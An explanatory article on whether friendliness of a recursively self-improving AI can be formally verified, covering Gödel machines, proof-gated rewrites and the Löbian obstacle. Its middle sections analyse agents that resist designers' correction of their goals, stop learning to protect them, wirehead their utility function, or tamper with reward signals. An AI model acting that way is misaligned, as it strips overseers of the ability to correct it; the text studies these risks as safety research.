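# Formal Verification of Friendliness in Recursively Self-Improving AI

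## What it would mean to verify that a self-improving AI is friendly

Friendly artificial intelligence is AI that reliably pursues goals that are good for people. The term comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was thinking mainly of AI that repeatedly improves itself, either by rewriting itself in place or by building a better version separately. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Here, "successor" means the next version in either case. Recursive self-improvement raises a worry that ordinary software does not, which is that later versions may not be friendly even if the first one is.

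One proposal is to verify friendliness by mathematical proof. Engineers already prove that certain programs meet precisely stated requirements, usually with a computer checking the proof, a practice called formal verification. Some researchers have hoped to extend it to an AI that rewrites itself, so that its builders could know before switching it on that it would keep pursuing the goal they gave it. Others think such a proof is logically impossible, or that only much smaller claims about much simpler systems can be proved.

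### Where the wish for a proof came from

The idea of a self-improving machine predates the idea of a friendly one. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) starts from that passage to explain today's talk of an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky was concerned with what such a machine would do with its abilities.

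Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendly AI by its actions, saying that an AI advanced enough to make real-world plans should benefit people and not harm them. He meant the definition to cover any system at or beyond that threshold, so a builder could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. Either safeguard might work well for a while but would fail once the AI improved. He left largely open which actions count as friendly ("Ask twenty different futurists, get twenty different answers"). He also sketched an ideal of perfect software, which never fails and whose designers know that it never fails, for reasons they could explain to a non-programmer.

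By 2005, Yudkowsky was writing about proof as a way to verify an AI's rewrites of itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) collects his remarks on the subject. His model was the verification of computer chips. No known algorithm could prove a processor design correct on its own within the age of the universe, he wrote, but people can choose the intermediate results, or lemmas, and a machine can then verify the whole proof. He hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could do the same for its own rewrites. If the underlying logic is consistent, a ten-thousand-step proof deserves as much trust as a ten-step one, which makes proof attractive to someone who expects a very long series of rewrites. In December 2008 he described a mind capable of "provably correct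 or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications" as part of the only way he could see to create a Friendly AI.

He probably meant less by this than readers might assume. MIRI thought it likely that he had in mind proofs about the AI's internal structure, as a ground for greater confidence, rather than proofs about its behaviour in the physical world. These are very different kinds of proof, and much of the later disagreement depends on which one a speaker is promising.

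*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) lists the verification of systems that modify or improve themselves, "possibly many times in succession", among its long-term priorities. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), written for the British research funding agency ARIA, suggests that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs might make powerful AI safe.

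Meanwhile, recursive self-improvement has come closer. The AI company Anthropic reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's newly merged code. Anthropic added that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing goals. The evaluation group METR later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR credited AI help with most of the speed-up, though with substantial uncertainty, and Salvaggio points out that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. In November, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

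### The parts of a verification

A formal verification involves a program, a specification, a proof and a checker. The program is the code that will run. The specification states what the program must do, in a language exact enough for mathematics. Writing one is harder than it sounds. For example, a specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers might require that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it. A program that always outputs an empty list meets that requirement, so the specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

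The proof is a chain of steps, each following by a fixed rule from the axioms or earlier steps, ending with the statement that the program meets the specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input. The checker rejects the proof if any step fails to follow. It can be a small, simple program because it does not have to find the proof, which is the hard part. Whatever does the checking, whether a person, a community or a machine, is called the verifier, and people dispute whether anyone can verify the verifier. The method works on real software. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, the core of a general-purpose operating system, whose proof gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

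A verification theorem for an AI is always conditional. In the form that Russell and colleagues give it, the theorem states that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, φ, then the AI's behaviour satisfies certain requirements, ψ. A verified system can therefore still fail its owners, because the assumptions may be false in the real world or the requirements may be wrong. Their example of wrong requirements is a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container onto the floor, it will dump and clean up the same dirt indefinitely, which satisfies the requirement better than cleaning the floor once. The requirement should have been to keep the floor clean.

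Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification captures what people actually want. Only verification can end in a proof. Proving a specification correct would require a formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to compare it with, and as Russell and colleagues observe, nobody has one.

Proofs of security are common in cryptography, but a system can meet its formal requirements and still be insecure. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could undo his encryption scheme only by factoring a very large number, which mathematicians assume to be hard. MIRI recounts that Ron Rivest soon pointed out a much easier attack, in which the attacker tricks the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's proof was correct, but the formal requirements didn't account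 for this kind of attack.

### A tank, a pump and a governor

An example small enough to prove in full shows what changes when a system can rewrite itself. A pump can raise or lower the water level in a tank by at most 1 metre per step, and the level must stay between 1 and 9 metres. A controller, which can be any program, proposes each change. A governor, which is a fixed component between the controller and the pump, lets an action through only if it satisfies a stated rule, in this case that the new level must be between 1 and 9 metres. If a proposal would break the rule, the pump does nothing in that step, which the governor always permits.

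The level is x and the proposed change is d. The claim is that a level that starts in range stays in range forever, whatever the controller proposes. The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds at the start and that each step preserves it.

- At the start, the level is in range by assumption.
- Suppose that after some number of steps the level x is in range. If x + d lies between 1 and 9, the governor lets the change through and the new level, x + d, is in range. If x + d lies outside, the pump does nothing and the level remains x, which was in range already.

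This proves that "the level is between 1 and 9 metres" is an invariant of the system, meaning a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller works, so the controller could be ten lines of code or a neural network that nobody understands.

The proof assumes that the governor has the true level and that only the pump changes it. If the tank starts at 1 metre and leaks 10 centimetres per step, the governor permits doing nothing, and one step later the water is at 0.9 metres, which is too low. The theorem is still true, but its assumptions, φ, are false in this case. The requirement is also too weak, because without a leak, a pump that never runs keeps the level in range forever but delivers no water.

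A governor, or any other filter, is sound if it never accepts something that fails the requirement, and complete if it never rejects something that meets it. The governor above is both. A cruder governor might ignore the proposed change and check only the present level, allowing every change when the level is between 2 and 8 metres and none otherwise. It is sound, because a change of at most 1 metre cannot take the level from that band out of the permitted range. But it is not complete, because at 8.5 metres it blocks a safe drop to 7.5 metres and every later change, so the pump never moves again. Safety requires only soundness, which even a governor that blocked everything would have. For the pump to be useful, the governor must also be complete to some degree.

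The proof by induction holds for every controller, so it still holds if the controller repeatedly rewrites itself, as long as the governor doesn't change.

The difficulty begins when the controller can also rewrite the governor. Suppose the water is at 5 metres and the controller installs a new governor that lets everything through. The level is still in range at that moment, but five steps later it can be 10 metres. Staying in range was an invariant of the old system but is not an invariant of the new one, so checking the level at the moment of the rewrite does not prove that it will stay in range. Each rewrite therefore has to preserve a stronger condition, which is that the level is in range and the governor is sound. Swapping in the crude governor would preserve this condition, but raising the upper limit in the rule to 9.5 metres would violate it.

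Such a system needs a gate, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed self-modification. The gate must accept a new governor only if that governor is sound, so it must determine from the governor's code what the governor would do for every possible level and change. This is easy if the governor is a line of arithmetic. But the gate is also code, and if the controller can rewrite it, the condition must expand again to include the soundness of the gate, and then of whatever checks changes to the gate.

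Stating the condition for the whole system at once avoids the regress. A version of the system is safe if no chain of rewrites starting from it, however long, ever leads to a water level out of range. A safe version therefore keeps the level in range itself and accepts only safe successors. Proving that the first version is safe takes the same induction as before, but over rewrites instead of steps. The proof must show that the first version and every version after it keep the level in range and pass on to their successors whatever property made that true. This property must survive every rewrite, including rewrites of the part that protects it.

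### What strong verification would have to claim

"Strong verification" has no settled technical definition and may not be the right name. In its strongest sense, it would mean a proof that a system will pursue its specified goal in every situation and through every self-modification. When the goal is friendliness instead of the water level, this consists of four separate claims.

1. Every situation. The proof must cover every circumstance the AI could meet. For the tank, a circumstance is a pair of numbers. An AI acts in a world that its designers know only in part, and Russell and colleagues consider this perhaps the most salient difference from traditional software, whose correctness engineers define against a fixed and known model of the machine. They suggest that it may be practical to prove instead that the AI acts correctly given the knowledge it has. That is a real guarantee, and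 a smaller one: an AI can act correctly on what it knows and still flood the town.

2. Every successor. The proof must reach the thousandth version as surely as the first, through rewrites of any component, including the one that checks rewrites. Here Russell and colleagues saw a difficulty of principle. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot establish in the obvious way that another system much like itself is accurate, and they left open whether anyone could get round this.

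3. The real goal and not a stand-in. What the proof establishes must be friendliness, and not some property that is easier to write down and usually goes along with it, as a correct water level usually goes along with a working water supply. MIRI judged this much harder than specifying security or safety, since it takes a good deal of philosophy, at which "humans are notoriously bad".

4. Certainty. The proof must leave no room for error, and published proofs sometimes contain errors. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues presented a new kind of digital signature with a four-page proof of a key theorem; two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof turned out to contain a mistake. A mechanical checker guards against slips of that sort, but people still have to trust the checker and the specification. MIRI concluded that nobody could ever build an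 AI that was provably friendly in the strongest sense. It wanted the proofs anyway, on the ground that a Friendly AI with a proof might work and one without a proof definitely would not. So the organisation most closely tied to the wish for a proof had, by 2013, already given up this part of the claim.

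## The case for requiring a proof before every self-modification

The strictest way to keep a self-improving AI friendly would be to require it to prove that each change to itself is acceptable before making it. In the tank example, the gate would accept a new version only if it came with a valid proof. Ordinary software already has something similar, called proof-carrying code. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it meets the receiver's requirement, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program. In a self-improving AI, the current version would supply both its successor and the proof, and the gate would check the proof.

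Proofs require a lot of resources, and MIRI conceded that they would not provide certainty. The argument for requiring them anyway depends on how many times a self-improving AI might rewrite itself.

### Why errors would not accumulate

Suppose that each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goal, independently of the others. The goal's chance of surviving a million rewrites is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. After ten million rewrites, it is about 0.005%. To have a 99% chance of surviving ten million rewrites, the AI would need a failure rate of about one in a billion per rewrite. Testers would need roughly three billion independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident of such a rate, and the result would hold only for conditions like those of the trials. A self-improving AI keeps moving away from those conditions because every version differs from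 the ones people tested.

Yudkowsky trusted a ten-thousand-step proof as much as a ten-step one because, as he wrote in a 2005 comment that MIRI quotes, "there are no independent sources of failure". Each rule of inference leads from true statements only to true statements, so if the axioms are true, the last line of the proof is as safe as the first. The same applies to a series of proofs about successive rewrites, provided that they all use the same axioms and the same checker. The AI then takes the risk of faulty axioms or a faulty checker only once, however many rewrites follow.

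The table compares the two kinds of risk, using an invented 10% chance that the foundations are bad.

| Number of rewrites | Goal survives, with an independent one-in-a-million risk per rewrite | Goal survives, with a single shared risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 million | 37% | 90% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 90% |

With these numbers, proof is worse than testing for the first hundred thousand rewrites and much better after that. The argument is therefore only as strong as the expectation that the AI will rewrite itself very many times. It gives little reason to require proofs from an AI that makes twenty large changes in total, each followed by a year of testing.

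Yudkowsky's condition was that the logic be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. A consistent system can still prove some false statements, but if it includes basic arithmetic, it cannot prove false statements of the kind that matters most here, such as "this program never outputs a forbidden command". If the program did output one on some input, the system could prove that by tracing the program's run on that input, and it would then contradict itself. Consistency is therefore enough for such claims about programs, but for claims about a physical machine, the axioms that describe the machine must also be true.

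Several failures would affect every proof at once. The specification may be wrong, or the checker may have a bug. The logic may be inconsistent, in which case every statement has a proof and the gate will accept any modification. The axioms may also leave out some of the physics. MIRI gives examples from cryptography, where security proofs usually ignore the power a computer draws and the radiation it emits. Attackers have broken some systems by analysing these statistically. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to attack an early version of RSA encryption by studying the error messages that followed failed attempts.

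A falling error rate could in principle stop errors from accumulating without proof. If the first version had a one in a million chance of making a mistake in rewriting itself, and each later version had half the chance of the one before, the total risk would stay below two in a million forever. General improvement in the AI would not ensure this, because an AI whose goal has already drifted could become better at rewriting itself without becoming better at preserving the original goal. Someone would have to guarantee that the error rate keeps falling, and tests on early versions cannot do that for much later ones.

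### The comparison with chip design

Yudkowsky (2006) returned to his comparison with chip design in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. His example was a chip with 155 million transistors, which its makers cannot patch after they sell it. People would miss errors in a proof of billions of steps. The theorem-proving programs of the time could not find such a proof unless people chose the lemmas, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

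The proof of a microprocessor design called the FM9801 shows what choosing the lemmas involves. According to Hunt's *Hardware Verification & Big Theorems*, the specification took about 900 lines and described a simple machine that executes exactly one instruction per step and has only the features a programmer can see. The actual design took 3,300 lines and was pipelined, which means it starts later instructions before finishing earlier ones. The theorem was that the two always compute the same results. Comparing them directly is awkward because a pipelined chip usually contains several half-finished instructions, while the simple machine never does. Jun Sawada, who carried out the proof, defined an intermediate description to connect the two and an invariant for the design to preserve. The theorem prover ACL2 then verified the entire model.

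An AI that rewrote itself in this way would have to find its own intermediate descriptions and invariants. It would also need a complete statement of what every rewrite must preserve, as a counterpart to the 900 lines. The comparison is weakest here, because a chip has a fixed instruction set and does not design its successor. MIRI did not expect anyone to verify a whole AI like this. It suggested that early systems might have several layers, with only the top control layer designed for formal proof.

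### How the Gödel machine works

The Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), is the most detailed design for an AI that proves its own rewrites beneficial. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. The machine runs two programs side by side. The solver interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for provably beneficial rewrites to any part of the software, including itself.

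The searcher starts with axioms that describe the machine's situation:

- Hardware axioms state how each cycle changes the contents of memory. One of them might state that the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one each cycle unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- Environment axioms state what the designers know about how the world responds to the machine's outputs. They need not identify one exact environment and can instead give a set of possible probability distributions.
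- Utility axioms state what counts as success. In Schmidhuber's main example, the utility u is the expected sum of all rewards from the present until the end of the machine's life. Related axioms set the cost of each computation, so time spent looking for proofs counts against the total.
- Initial-state axioms describe the memory at the start, including the machine's own program. This is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

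The machine also has the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability. Only six instructions can alter a proof under construction. They do things like add an axiom or apply a rule of inference to two earlier lines, and none of them can insert a line that doesn't follow.

The searcher tries out short programs, called proof techniques, that generate proofs, instead of going through all possible proofs in order of length, which would take exponentially long. In each round it doubles the time available and gives every technique a share proportional to its initial probability. If a technique has probability P and needs f steps to produce a proof, the search takes at most f/P steps, up to a constant factor. Schmidhuber calls this optimal because the slowdown, 1/P, doesn't grow as the problems get harder. But with ten possible instructions, a technique twenty instructions long has a probability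 of 1 in 10^20, so the search could take 10^20 times as long as running that technique directly. He expects the machine to reduce this slowdown by rewriting its own searcher, and suggests that designers give it useful theorems at the start.

Before the machine can run a candidate rewrite, it must prove what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. In simplified notation, the theorem has the form

u(switch to the candidate at time t) > u(do not switch at time t).

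The theorem specifies a future time t because checking the proof and preparing the switch take time. After finding the proof, the machine confirms that t has not yet passed, waits until then, and hands control to the candidate program. That program may then overwrite all the software, but not the few items reserved by the hardware, such as the clock.

Schmidhuber calls a rewrite that passes this test "globally optimal". The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of not switching yet and continuing to search, since the machine may find a better rewrite later. Suppose the current candidate is worth 10, but in an hour the searcher would find one worth 15, and the delay loses 1. Waiting is then worth 14, so the target theorem is false, and a machine with true axioms will not prove it. "Globally optimal" therefore means only that the rewrite beats whatever this particular searcher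 would have gone on to achieve, which may be little if the searcher is slow.

The same inequality covers later rewrites, including a harmful second rewrite made possible by a harmless first one. Schmidhuber argues that the utility of switching already includes everything that follows from it, so a proof that the first rewrite is beneficial takes the second into account. Such a proof has to account for what a successor will do based on its own proofs, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits this kind of reasoning.

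Nothing in the Gödel machine's design requires it to keep demanding a proof before each self-modification. Schmidhuber points out that in some environments the machine earns the highest reward by repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. It might then delete its proof searcher to save time. Any protection of friendliness therefore depends entirely on the utility function.

### What the design assumes, and attempts to build it

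Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes a formal utility function and a consistent set of axioms. For the rewrites to be beneficial in reality, the axioms must also be true of the hardware and the environment. The theorem holds for any formal utility function, whether or not it is friendly. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a lifespan of a hundred years spends the first ten building faster hardware out of the physical resources around it. If its utility function leaves people out, their need for those resources doesn't count against using them.

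Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013) describes an attempt by Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group. In his system, Sleight, a running program can inspect and change its own code and internal state. It divides its work into very small blocks and can stop between any two of them, which gave it about 50 million chances per second to examine itself on an ordinary desktop computer. Steunebrink considered that part of the problem solved, but he was still working on how to describe the system's operating rules within a program that the system itself was running. Automated theorem provers usually assume that whatever they are reasoning about doesn't change, but here the prover would have to reason about a system that includes itself, as it runs with limited time and memory.

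Steunebrink doubted that anyone could simply start a Gödel machine and wait for results. He thought people might have to raise an AI somewhat like a child, with regular tests and corrections, and he also worked on that approach. Some later self-improving systems modelled on the Gödel machine test their rewrites instead of proving them beneficial.

### Whether such a machine would keep its goal

A machine that can rewrite all of itself could replace its utility function with one that gives huge rewards for doing nothing. Schmidhuber replies that the machine must first prove the change beneficial according to its current utility function, which doesn't count the new function's rewards as a benefit.

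The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a more general version of this argument that doesn't depend on proofs. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is to express their goals as a utility function. *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), a post on his website Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a machine that plays both chess and checkers and must decide how much each game matters. Another drive is to protect the utility function from change. An agent uses its current goal to choose between futures, and it will usually achieve more of that goal if it keeps pursuing it. A robot that cares only about chess would resist acquiring an interest in checkers, because it would then play less chess.

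Omohundro allowed that an agent might sometimes agree to change its goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives two examples. A very poor system might accept payment from a marketer to adopt the goal of promoting the marketer's products, and a defeated military system might agree to keep only some of its original goals if the alternative were destruction. In both cases the agent still judges by its old goals, but other parties have made keeping them intact a worse option by that standard than changing them.

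Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step, an agent in their model chooses an action and also its policy (the rule for choosing actions) or utility function for the next step. It can make any modification at any time. This gives the agent more power than a real system would have, so a guarantee that it won't misuse that power also covers weaker agents. The utility of each step is between 0 and 1, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ).

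Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. As an illustration with invented numbers, if γ is 0.9, the highest possible total is 10. An agent that plays well earns an average of 0.6 per step, for a total of 6. An agent that no longer pursues chess rewards earns 0.1 per step, for a total of 1. Whether the AI makes the change depends on how it values the future.

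| Kind of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future one | Current or future | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Current | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its current one | Future | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because its future self will then rate everything as perfect. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy this, and people may struggle to stop it. The ignorant agent judges by the right goal but doesn't realise that modifying itself will change how it plays, so it is indifferent to the modification and may make it by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it expects to play badly after a change and judges that a loss by its current goal.

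Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, then every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by that function. Like the proof for the tank, their proof uses induction over steps. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the policy at some later step is also optimal, and consider a successor that would act worse than the first policy after some observation. The agent gives every observation at least a small probability, so this successor has a lower expected value than the first policy, and an optimal agent won't choose it. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem is more useful for safety because it covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties at random.

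The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must optimise perfectly from the start and know what each modification would do to it. Its utility function and its predictions about the world must depend only on its actions in the world and what it observes, not on its modifications. This excludes Omohundro's marketer, who pays the agent because it has modified itself. The theorem also applies only to situations that the agent's own choices lead to. It doesn't rule out a successor that would behave terribly in a situation the agent expects never to reach, though somebody else might put the successor there.

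Even a perfectly preserved goal may not be the one the designers wanted. The theorem doesn't rule out that the chess agent could leave its utility function alone and tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins. The Gödel machine has a similar weakness. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the machine's total reward goes up by 3 whenever two particular bits of memory are both 1, and he assumes that only outside inputs can change those bits. If the machine could set them itself, it could prove that doing so was beneficial.

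A realistic agent will also resist its designers if they try to correct a mistake in its original utility function. If they want it to learn its goals gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning, because learning would change the goals it currently uses to judge its choices. It may also stop exploring its surroundings when exploration lowers its expected utility. If the agent succeeds in protecting its goals from change, any error in the original utility function becomes permanent.

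These results explain why an AI might want to keep its goal, but a real AI has limited time and knowledge and could still get a rewrite wrong. Steunebrink warned in the MIRI interview that a program that modifies itself directly may be unable to undo the change. The proof requirement is meant to address this risk. Like a realistic agent, the Gödel machine judges rewrites by its present utility function and takes their later effects into account, but it adopts a rewrite only when it has a proof. Researchers continue to study agents that reason with probabilities instead. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results about when agents that maximise expected utility will preserve their own properties.

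### The cost of proofs and the truth of the axioms

A common objection is that proofs are too hard to find. Schmidhuber replied that important mathematical results, such as the four-colour theorem, already depended heavily on automated proof search, and that where a proof is truly hard to find, people face the same limits as machines. The comparison with people doesn't answer the objection, because people don't usually wait for a proof before they improve something. The point about automated proof search has become more convincing, since AI systems are now far better at finding proofs than they were when he wrote.

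The AI can choose rewrites that are easy to prove acceptable. It only has to prove this for the program it has designed, not decide whether any arbitrary program is acceptable. For example, it can justify a faster version of a subroutine by proving that the new version gives the same outputs in half the time, without working out exact utilities. Small changes of plan can also be easy to justify. Schmidhuber imagines a robot with an empty fridge at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops close. It can prove that it should set out now and leave the details of the route for later.

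This works less well for neural networks. Retraining one can change billions of parameters at once, and usually no short argument shows that the new values preserve what mattered about the old ones. A strict proof requirement would block the method developers now use most to improve AI. It would also reject some good rewrites for which no proof exists. A supporter can accept both drawbacks and conclude that developers should build self-improving AI differently, or can adopt MIRI's suggestion of verifying only the top layer, though the layers below would then keep changing without proofs.

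The other main objection is that the axioms about the hardware are never quite true. Some hardware errors are random, as when a stray particle flips a bit of memory. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware is subject to errors, and says a realistic Gödel machine should treat its theorems as true only with some probability. Random errors mean that each rewrite again carries an independent risk of failure. If a random fault makes the gate accept a bad rewrite one time in a million, the chance of surviving a million rewrites could again be as low as 37%.

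But random faults are easy to reduce. Suppose three computers check every proof, and a rewrite goes ahead only if all three accept it. If each accepts a bad proof one time in a million, independently of the others, all three will do so one time in 10^18. Over ten million rewrites, the total risk is at most one in a hundred billion. Running the same tests three times would not help nearly as much, because each run would miss the same untested cases.

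Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose the hardware axioms leave out heat. The searcher then finds a rewrite that runs the processor at full speed all the time, and proves it beneficial because the axioms don't include any harm from doing so. The real machine overheats and corrupts the memory that holds the gate. All three computers would have accepted the proof, because it was valid. A search for beneficial rewrites will tend to find the ones that only look beneficial because an axiom is wrong.

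The best reply is that every rewrite relies on the same axioms, so engineers can spend years examining them before switching the machine on, whereas they could never examine a million separate rewrites that closely. Engineers can also make the hardware easier to describe. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that fine-tuning neural networks to match human preferences is inadequate for safety. It calls for designs that stay safe even against a hostile AI, with safety built into the physical and digital infrastructure as well as the AI itself. Engineers can also choose more cautious axioms, such as one that assumes the memory works only below a certain temperature. But the AI can prove fewer rewrites acceptable when it has fewer assumptions about the machine to work from.

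## Whether an AI can prove that its successors are trustworthy

An AI with true axioms and unlimited time to search for proofs could still be unable to approve a successor. Suppose the AI acts only on proofs and designs a successor that does the same but finds proofs faster. Before building the successor, the AI must prove that the successor's actions will be acceptable, which requires proving that whatever the successor proves is true. The AI cannot prove this if both use the same formal system and that system is consistent.

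*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle because it follows from Löb's theorem. The paper used "tiling" to describe agents that approve the construction of others very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

### What Gödel and Löb proved

Let T be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check any proof. Examples are Peano arithmetic, which describes the whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard theory of sets, which is strong enough for almost all of mathematics.

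Statements and proofs are strings of symbols, so numbers can encode them, and T can express claims about its own proofs as claims about numbers. □φ stands for "T has a proof of φ", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it has no proof of ⊥, a claim T can express as ¬□⊥.

- Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.
- Löb's theorem: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

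T cannot prove its own consistency, and it can prove "if T has a proof of φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains why Löb's result is surprising, using the example of a famous conjecture that is false, though nobody knows it yet. If T could prove the seemingly harmless claim "if T proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true", it would also prove the false conjecture.

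The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T has a proof of L, then φ." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. □L → □(□L → φ). By the definition of L, a proof of L easily becomes a proof of "□L → φ".
2. □L → □□L. If T has a proof of L, a computer can check it, and T can prove that the check succeeds.
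3. □L → □φ. By lines 1 and 2, a proof of L would give T proofs of both "□L → φ" and "□L", and φ follows from those.
4. □L → φ. This combines line 3 with the assumption that □φ → φ.
5. L. Line 4 is exactly what L states.
6. □L. T has just proved L.
7. φ. This follows from lines 4 and 6.

Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is ⊥. If T proved that it had no proof of a contradiction, it would prove □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove ⊥.

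Neither theorem is a reason to doubt T. Mathematicians generally believe that everything Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true, but they cannot prove this using only Peano arithmetic.

### How the obstacle arises

Suppose that an agent takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. By reading the successor's code, it can prove the first of these statements, but it needs the second:

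- If the successor takes action b, then T has a proof that b is safe.
- If the successor takes action b, then b is safe.

To conclude that an action is safe because the successor has proved it safe, the agent must prove □(b is safe) → (b is safe) for every action b the successor might take, where □ means "provable in T". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. The agent would therefore have to prove that every possible action is safe, which would make the successor's checks pointless.

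In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) worked this out for a design close to the Gödel machine. Their agent has a fallback plan, such as doing nothing, and a "suggester", a clever component that its designers don't fully trust. The suggester proposes an action, along with a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and otherwise follows the fallback.

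Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback. The agent would need the same argument to justify building a successor of the same design, but the argument depends on T proving only truths. If T could prove this about itself, it would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst plan available.

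The agent can't predict exactly what its successor will do if the successor is better at choosing actions, so it can't avoid the problem by proving each of those actions safe in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the agent to approve its successor without knowing which actions the successor will take. They called this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Similarly, a person can be confident that a chess champion will beat a beginner without being able to predict the champion's moves.

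The problem of reasoning this way about a smarter successor is called Vingean reflection. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists it as one of four research topics in the design of highly reliable agents.

The mathematician Nik Weaver showed in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that the obstacle affects even simple delegation. In one of his examples, a machine builds an assistant that uses the same theory and reports when it has proved a certain statement. The machine can conclude from the report that the statement has a proof, but not that it is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it can predict that the proof will pass. The machine can't fully rely on its own reasoning either, because it might have a short argument that a proof exists when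 the proof itself is too long to write out.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine has the same problem and a second one. Before rewriting itself, the machine must prove that switching is better than continuing unchanged. But it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could prove anything, so by continuing unchanged it might happen to "prove" that it should follow the best possible plan, and do so. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

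### Why weaker theories run out

A theory can prove that a weaker theory is reliable. Let T₀ be the starting theory, T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ be T₁ plus the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can then approve a successor that uses T₂.

| Version | Theory it uses | Strongest successor it can approve in this way |
|---|---|---|
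| Original agent | T₃ | One that uses T₂ |
| First successor | T₂ | One that uses T₁ |
| Second successor | T₁ | One that uses T₀ |
| Third successor | T₀ | None |

The third successor can't approve an exact copy of itself. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts with T₇ and can rewrite itself only seven times. Starting with a higher theory only delays the limit. Logicians can define a theory stronger than T₀, T₁, T₂ and every other theory in the series, but an agent using it would have to choose one theory from the series for its successor, leaving only finitely many rewrites. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls this forced descent through weaker and weaker theories the "Löbian obstacle".

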